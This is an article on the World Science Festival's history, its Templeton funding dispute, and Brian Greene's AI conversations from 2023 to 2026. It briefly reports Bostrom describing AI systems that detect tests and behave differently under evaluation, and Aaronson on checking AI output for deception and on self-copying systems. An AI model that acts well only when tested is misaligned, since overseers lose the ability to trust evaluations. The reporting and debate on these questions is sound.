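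In 2014 the founders added World Science U, an online teaching platform. Reports from that August, collected in World Science Festival's *In the News*, describe physics courses at several levels, taught mostly through video. A related program, World Science Scholars, gives mathematically talented high school students two years of mentoring by researchers. The Australian festival began in March 2016. The Queensland Museum Network hosts it every year in Brisbane, and the festival's website lists partners for 2026.

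By 2019 the New York festival had about 70 events, according to Columbia News' *Brian Greene Popularizes Science for the Public*, up from 46 in its first year.

The audience totals are harder to interpret. DiTomasso reported more than 1.5 million visitors to the New York festival by 2016, while NYU Skirball's *World Science Festival*, publicity for the 2018 edition, gives more than 2.5 million. That implies roughly a million more visitors from one or two festivals, after an average of under 200,000 a year. The organizers may have counted passers-by, since in 2017 they put a 12-ton aquarium in Times Square. The festival now claims more than 3.5 million visitors worldwide and over 250 million views of its digital, educational and broadcast programs. A view may last only a few seconds, and one person can account for many. Even so, far more people have watched the festival on a screen than in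 person.

The schedule has changed accordingly. In 2024, World Science Festival still held a cluster of live events in New York, from 30 May to 2 June, which it called "Spring into Science". For late October 2025 to early August 2026, World Science Festival's *Past Events* lists fifteen Friday programs of an hour or an hour and a half, two live question-and-answer sessions with Greene, and one gala. The Friday programs usually came two weeks apart, with a break in the winter. The page lists nothing like a festival week in that period, although the organization still mentions an annual one in its description of itself.

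The gala took place on 27 October 2025 at Jazz at Lincoln Center. World Science Festival's *Rising with Reason* (2025) describes a seated dinner, science-themed cocktails and an original performance in honor of pioneering scientists. The gala still reflects the founders' old ambition of matching New York's concert halls, but the organization's regular work now looks more like that of a video channel.

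### The money, and the argument over Templeton

The Simons Foundation, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the John Templeton Foundation provided the festival's founding support. Simons and Sloan are major funders of science, and Greene already had a relationship with Sloan. Templeton also funds scientific research, but it is better known for encouraging exchanges between science and religion. Other backers in 2008 included the Rockefeller Foundation and the bank Credit Suisse. Templeton still supports the festival, notably the "Big Ideas" and "Rethinking Reality" series and World Science Scholars.

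Templeton's involvement led to a public argument in 2009. The organizers had invited the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne to join a panel on science and faith with a religious evolutionist, a philosopher and a priest who was also an astronomer. Coyne declined and published his letter on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in the post *In which I refuse an invitation to the World Science Festival* (2009). The next day, at Day's request, he posted the founders' side there in *World Science Festival Redux* (2009).

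Day and Greene had written to Coyne and other critics before he withdrew. They said that no sponsor had any say in the program, and that they had turned down money, sometimes a lot of it, from sponsors who wanted influence over it. They also argued that because the festival already explored how science relates to art, government, business and literature, leaving out religion would be a "cowardly omission".

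Coyne replied that literature and dance do not compete with science, whereas religion rests on a worldview that contradicts science. He thought a panel on science and faith was as inappropriate as one on medicine and homeopathy. He accepted that Templeton had no editorial control, but objected that the foundation would use its sponsorship as proof that it was in serious discussion with scientists. He compared the festival's position to that of members of Congress, who are not supposed to take gifts from people affected by their votes, because even the appearance of a conflict of interest does damage.

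Gary Rosen, a Templeton executive, answered in the comments that the foundation supported work in all the major faiths. He asked why Coyne would pass up a chance to argue his case in public. Coyne said nobody could settle such a question in an hour on stage and that he preferred to address it in writing.

The founders' letter is a good answer to the suspicion that Templeton was choosing the panels, but not to Coyne's point about lending the foundation respectability. Coyne's case against holding the discussion at all is weaker. Many people who come to a science festival are religious, and they can reasonably wonder how scientists think about religion. The organizers had also invited a well-known opponent of the view that science and religion are compatible, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had wanted an uncritical panel.

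The 2010 panel was easier to criticize. Sean Carroll, a physicist who had attended and admired the festival, wrote on his blog Preposterous Universe that he did not mind a discussion of religion and that the money had to come from somewhere. But two of the four speakers, Francisco Ayala and Paul Davies, had won the Templeton Prize, the other two were scholars of religion, and none represented the many scientists who think that science and religion conflict. Carroll thought Templeton gave "a giant megaphone" to people who sincerely held opinions it liked, not that it had bribed anyone.

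Carroll at first doubted that the festival would have held the event without Templeton, then withdrew the remark because he did not know how the panel had come about. In *Templeton back at the World Science Festival* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010), Coyne asked whether the foundation had made the panel a condition of its support, and noted that it had also funded Greene's work. He had no evidence of such a condition, and the founders had ruled out such arrangements the year before. Carroll's complaint about balance is stronger because it depends only on the list of speakers, but it concerned a single event. One of his readers counted 37 events on that year's program and found no other about religion.

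### Honors for public engagement

Greene has received several awards for explaining physics to the public, beginning with the Gemant Award in 2003, five years before the festival began. The American Association of Physics Teachers gave him its Richtmyer Memorial Lecture Award in 2011 for outstanding contributions to physics and for communicating them effectively to physics educators. In 2025 he received the Bhaumik Award, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science gives for public engagement with science.

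Columbia's engineering alumni gave Greene the Pupin Medal in 2022. Columbia Engineering's *Pupin Medal* says the award recognizes service to the nation in science, engineering or technology, with an impact beyond the recipient's own profession. Its short text about Greene cites his work on superstrings and topology change and his book *Until the End of Time*, but does not mention the festival, which seems an obvious reason to choose him. Lederman, whom the students questioned at the first festival, had received the medal in 2000, partly for trying to improve science teaching in secondary schools.

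## How did Greene come to host discussions of AI, and what does he think himself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) was on the World Science Festival's program from the first year, but for a long time Greene left it to other moderators. On 31 May 2008 Charlie Rose chaired a panel that was mostly about genes, brains and morality. Its description, World Science Festival's *What it Means to be Human* (2008), also mentions "the emergence of artificial intelligence", and the speakers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. A year later the comedian and journalist Faith Salie moderated World Science Festival's *Battlestar Galactica* (2009), in which actors from the television series discussed intelligent machines with two roboticists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was also there, according to Discover's *BSG at the World Science Festival*.

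The tone became more serious. World Science Festival's *Caution* (2015), the text for a discussion that year, quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that creating intelligent machines could be both the biggest event in human history and the last. The radio host John Schaefer moderated a 2017 program on computer creativity, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. On 31 May 2019 (Gerald W. Lynch Theater, 2019), the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the AI researcher Yann LeCun joined a panel on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can match people at any intellectual task. The entrepreneur Daniel Sieberg was probably the moderator, since the World Science Festival lists him first among the speakers.

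Greene's own run of programs about AI seems to have begun on 21 September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then AI was widely discussed, and the festival was moving towards smaller conversations that Greene hosted himself. The subject also suited him, because he thinks the mind is entirely physical and so has reason to wonder whether engineers could build one.

### LeCun, Bubeck and Harris in 2023

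That first program was about large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. Developers train them on huge amounts of text. The model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve these predictions. The finished model writes by choosing one word at a time.

World Science Festival's *AI* (2023) lists three guests: LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research; and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology. The fullest written account is a viewer's detailed summary under a copy of the video, but it is a weak source.

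According to this summary, LeCun argued that skill with language is not intelligence, and that the models of 2023 could not plan and did not understand the physical world. He wanted researchers to aim first for a machine something like a cat, which would learn how the world works by watching video and choose its actions by predicting their consequences. He expected such systems to replace language models within five years.

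Bubeck was more impressed. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had written him a poem proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and had drawn a unicorn in an obscure programming language. He thought it could reason, though not really plan. The discussion did not settle whether planning would need a new design or would come with larger models.

LeCun's prediction has until 2028 to come true, but it looks doubtful. Nothing has replaced language models, and by late 2026 systems built on them were solving research problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Mathematical proofs can't settle the separate question of whether these systems understand the physical world as a cat does.

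Harris was worried about competition between AI companies. He argued that social media firms had competed for attention, and that Facebook's feature for recommending groups had led people into extremist ones. AI companies, he said, were now racing to release products in the same way. LeCun replied that people have always blamed new technology for social troubles and that political polarization is older than social media. He also said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. This may be true, but it does not answer Harris, whose argument about competition would hold even if AI had no desires.

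One viewer wished Harris had been given more time, and the video's chapter list supports the complaint. Greene introduced him 71 minutes into a program of less than two hours, after LeCun and Bubeck had each spent about half an hour presenting the technology.

### Bengio's warning, and the "artificial Einstein"

On 19 April 2024 Greene interviewed Yoshua Bengio for World Science Festival's *Why a Forefather of AI Fears the Future* (2024). Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the same technology, but reached opposite conclusions about its dangers. DesPardes' *Why a Forefather of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Fears the Future* quotes Bengio as saying that AI systems will be "like a new species that might be smarter than us", and that people should be very careful before taking that step.

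The comparison holds even if machines have no will to dominate, since people have wiped out many species without meaning to, because they wanted the land. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value. Bengio warns that if this work fails, a system more intelligent than its makers could do great harm.

In June that year Greene discussed AI as a tool for science. World Science Festival's *Fundamental Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is about whether the next breakthrough will come from an "artificial Einstein" or from a person working with one. The guests, listed in Gerald W. Lynch Theater's *FUNDAMENTAL SCIENCE IN THE AGE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2024), were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Daphne Koller, who applies machine learning to drug discovery; and Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica. The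 question was speculative then, but within two and a half years mathematicians had seen both kinds of breakthrough, and Greene was asking when physicists would see them too.

### Could a machine be conscious?

Greene hosted two discussions of machine consciousness in the summer of 2024. The first, probably on 1 June, brought together the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Rufin VanRullen. In its announcement, the World Science Festival asks whether AI can be conscious and whether it can help explain human consciousness.

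Chalmers and Seth returned on 19 July for World Science Festival's *What Creates Consciousness?* (2024). The chapter list on a copy of the video shows that Greene began with whether an artificial system will ever become conscious, then turned to Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why an experience such as seeing red feels like anything. Explaining how a brain tells red from green is also difficult, but neuroscientists are making progress on it.

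They then discussed a well-known thought experiment. Mary knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. If she learns something new when she first sees red, the physical facts seem to have left something out. Chalmers takes this as evidence that physical explanation is incomplete. Seth prefers to work on what he calls the "real problem", explaining particular features of experience by particular mechanisms in the brain, and hopes that the hard problem will fade as this succeeds. An article in UX Magazine the following month proposed dividing the hard problem into a philosophical part about where consciousness fits in nature and a scientific part about how it arises in animals with brains.

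Chalmers and Seth also disagree about whether machines could be conscious. Chalmers doubts that physics explains experience, but he sees no reason why silicon could not support it. Seth expects a biological explanation and suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Greene shares Seth's confidence in physical explanation and Chalmers's openness to silicon.

### Bostrom and Marcus in 2026

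Bostrom, who had been on the 2009 *Battlestar Galactica* panel, returned for the World Science Festival's *Artificial Utopia?*, which was online by April 2026. He described research showing that advanced AI systems can detect tests and behave differently during them. This matters for alignment because developers rely on tests to predict how a system will behave, and a system that behaves well only during tests would pass them. He and Greene also discussed whether life would still seem worth living if machines did all the necessary work.

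World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* (2026) was about what it would take to build a machine that "genuinely reasons like a human being". The guest, on 15 May 2026, was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. According to the description, AI companies were quietly abandoning the idea that making models bigger would be enough. The description also raises the questions of whether AI creativity is real or a convincing imitation, and who would benefit from advanced AI.

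In the same month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that a square grid was essentially the best arrangement. The model found a better one, using results from a branch of number theory that specialists in the problem would not have known. Marcus may still be right that size alone did not produce such results, but the disproof made it much harder to argue that the systems could not reason.

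### Aaronson and the future of mathematics

In autumn 2026 Greene spoke with two people directly affected by this progress. One was Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician closely involved with the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had solved a famous problem about those equations in September, and Plus reported friction over how to divide the credit between AI and human mathematicians. Greene later mentioned that they had discussed how unreadable the AI's proofs were.

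The other was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI for two years from 2022. He had already appeared with Greene in a program on quantum computing. Their November conversation, World Science Festival's *Are There Problems Beyond the Reach of AI?*, is the best source for Greene's opinions, because he volunteers many of them. Greene began by recalling that he had told his daughter this may be "among the most consequential moments in the history of the human species".

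Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published solutions to 372 open problems. Greene asked whether AI was good only at finding counterexamples, since the Erdős and Navier–Stokes results were both counterexamples. Aaronson agreed that this was a strength, because a machine can try thousands of strange constructions without getting tired or discouraged. But the new batch included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which dates from 2001. The conjecture is roughly that, for a large class of problems, no fast method can give better approximate answers than one standard method already does. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on it for many years. She told him that the proof read as if its author were on psychedelics, with the main ideas hidden and the key claims scattered.

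In another result, OpenAI's model disproved a 2007 conjecture by Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg that a quantum computer could not carry out every possible operation quickly, even with free access to any ordinary yes-or-no function. It follows that nobody can prove black holes safe from a certain kind of tampering, which would create a wall of high-energy radiation at the edge, without first proving that some problems solvable with limited memory cannot be solved in limited time. Aaronson texted the physicist Daniel Harlow, who had studied the question, expecting him to be excited. Harlow replied that everyone already knew this and asked why he should care.

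The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still open when Greene and Aaronson spoke. OpenAI's model had proved only a weaker version. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed later that month.

Greene suggested that mathematicians might become more like archaeologists, who make their names by finding buried objects, excavating them carefully and explaining what they mean. Aaronson liked the idea, and said that biologists write papers about bears without making the bear a co-author. But he said it would suit established researchers better than young ones, who have always proved themselves by solving a problem nobody else could. Greene thought young mathematicians could make their reputations by interpreting results instead, though he conceded that this "may be a different talent".

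Greene also argued that, whatever happens, people will remain the only judges of what interests them. He compared mathematics to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book, nearly all of them worthless. Someone has to decide which theorems are worth having. He is right, but this may leave people little to do. Aaronson had said earlier that AI might come to ask questions that people find better than their own. If so, people would still judge the results, but only as an audience.

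Aaronson gives a more practical reason why people are still needed. No AI system is yet known to be reliably aligned, so people have to check AI output for mistakes and deception, and some of them must understand mathematics, physics and programming to do that. This gives students a better reason to learn these subjects than the hope of becoming an archaeologist, but it holds only while alignment remains unsolved.

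### Physics and creativity

Greene has tried AI on his own research. A couple of years earlier, he had written some papers with a natural next step that he never had the time or drive to take. When he first gave this kind of work to AI, the results were not worth much. By autumn 2026 they were good enough, in principle, for a paper. He did not want to write it, because he saw little point unless the result was "earth-shattering". He added that a problem like this would once have been typical work for a young student.

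This was an informal trial by one physicist, but he knew the papers well enough to judge the answer. Aaronson's friends in physics similarly said AI was weaker in their field than in mathematics, where problems are self-contained and their answers can be checked. They guessed that physics would see similar progress in six to twelve months. Kenneth Chang of *The New York Times* also described physics as a different case from mathematics, in a report that appeared in Russian translation on 1 December 2026.

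Greene is willing to call AI creative, or at least thinks the word is a matter of taste. When people object that AI only combines existing ideas, he likes to answer that Einstein took the geometry for general relativity from Bernhard Riemann. Some people get angry at this, he said. They have a point, since Einstein also had to see that gravity was geometric. Aaronson himself thought AI "less outstanding" at inventing new techniques. But Greene's answer is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that combining old ideas can never be creative.

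In art, Greene cares who made the work. He said he might go once to hear a symphony by an AI, for the novelty, but would not go back, because he values the connection with another human life. Then *The New York Times* invited readers to compare a human piece of music with an AI one, and he preferred the AI's, a story he told at his own expense. It shows that he needs to be told which pieces a human wrote, but it does not refute his view, which concerns who made the music rather than how it sounds.

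### Risk and regulation

Greene was blunter about the AI companies than about anything else. When Aaronson said their chief executives were begging the world to regulate them, Greene asked whether this wasn't self-serving, a way to appear responsible while they "barrel it on forward regardless".

Aaronson answered that he had worked at OpenAI and that people there were really worried and talked about the dangers at every lunch. He found it absurd that a company would advertise its product by warning that it could destroy the world. He thought each company felt trapped in a race and wanted to build the technology before a less careful rival did. He admitted that working on the alignment team had skewed his view. His testimony is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't answer Greene's complaint, because a company can be sincerely afraid and still find it convenient to wait for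 someone else to stop it.

Greene proposed that company leaders should be criminally liable for disasters. He said fines would not change their behavior, because even billions of dollars is too little to matter to them. He pointed to medicine, where regulators keep unsafe products off the market and companies are in serious trouble if they fail. But approval before release and punishment afterwards are separate policies. The threat of prison is less useful than prior approval against the worst outcomes, because an executive who continues despite believing that the product could kill everyone has already accepted a worse risk than prison. Criminal liability would do more to prevent smaller disasters, which are also more likely.

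Aaronson did not directly address the idea of criminal liability, but he wanted rules at least as strict as those for aviation, where federal investigators take charge after a crash and the manufacturer does not get to choose which data to share. He also wanted protection for whistleblowers, a requirement that companies tell the government which models they are training internally, and an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate on safety. He thought there should ideally be a treaty against AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that nobody understands.

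Greene suspected that only a catastrophe would bring about stronger action, and hoped it would not be "horrific". Aaronson feared that Greene was right. A security incident that summer had already alarmed the public although nobody was hurt, and Aaronson expected other incidents to hurt people within a year or two if nothing changed.

### What Greene thinks about conscious machines

Greene told Aaronson that he has long thought of consciousness as sufficiently rich and integrated information processing, which happens in brains but could also happen in a suitably built computer. He does not think today's AI systems are conscious, but both men are polite to them, which Greene calls hedging his bets.

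He had said much the same in August 2026 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to Shortform's *Top Scientist REVEALS* (2026), a summary of the interview, he expects that people will gradually come to treat artificial systems as conscious, even though nobody will be able to prove that they are. He also warned about a few people controlling powerful AI. The Diary Of CEO's *Top Scientist REVEALS* (2026), the publicity for the interview, promises to reveal "why AI may deserve human rights", but the summary only raises the question of whether shutting down a conscious machine would be like killing someone.

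Aaronson instead hesitates to attribute consciousness to anything that people can copy, restart or restore from a backup, because it is unclear what harming such a thing would mean. If an AI had the right to vote, a billion copies of it would win every election. He would take the idea of a conscious machine more seriously if the machine ran on noisy hardware and could never be duplicated. Greene asked whether he would then consider it conscious or only feel a moral responsibility towards it, and Aaronson said he did not know how to answer.

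It was the right question, because it is hard to see why the number of copies should matter for pain, even though it matters for voting. If scientists learned to duplicate people, nobody would conclude that people had stopped feeling. On Greene's view, a copied machine could suffer as much as a unique one, so he and Aaronson disagree more than the friendly end of their discussion suggests.

### Greene as an interviewer

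Greene is at his best when a technical claim needs checking. He asked Aaronson whether a computer had verified the unique games proof, and had him explain how such a check works. He also asked about the failures. OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, and it had failed on roughly nine out of ten. Aaronson said he would love to have that success rate himself, and added that the model had spent only three hours on each problem. Greene was also direct about personal responsibility, asking whether Aaronson would have released the models that OpenAI did. Aaronson said he might have released something, but more slowly.

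He is less demanding about politics. Aaronson claimed that America's lead in AI gives China a reason to agree to a treaty. Greene did not raise the equally plausible argument that a country that is behind has more reason to keep going. He also let Aaronson speculate that tiny quantum events, amplified in the brain, might be related to consciousness and free will, though a similar suggestion from Edward Witten had made Greene uneasy a year earlier.

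The format makes these omissions matter more. In 2023 LeCun and Harris could answer each other on stage, but Marcus and Aaronson appeared six months apart, each alone with Greene. Only Greene could raise any objections Marcus might have had to Aaronson's account of AI, and he largely agreed with that account.
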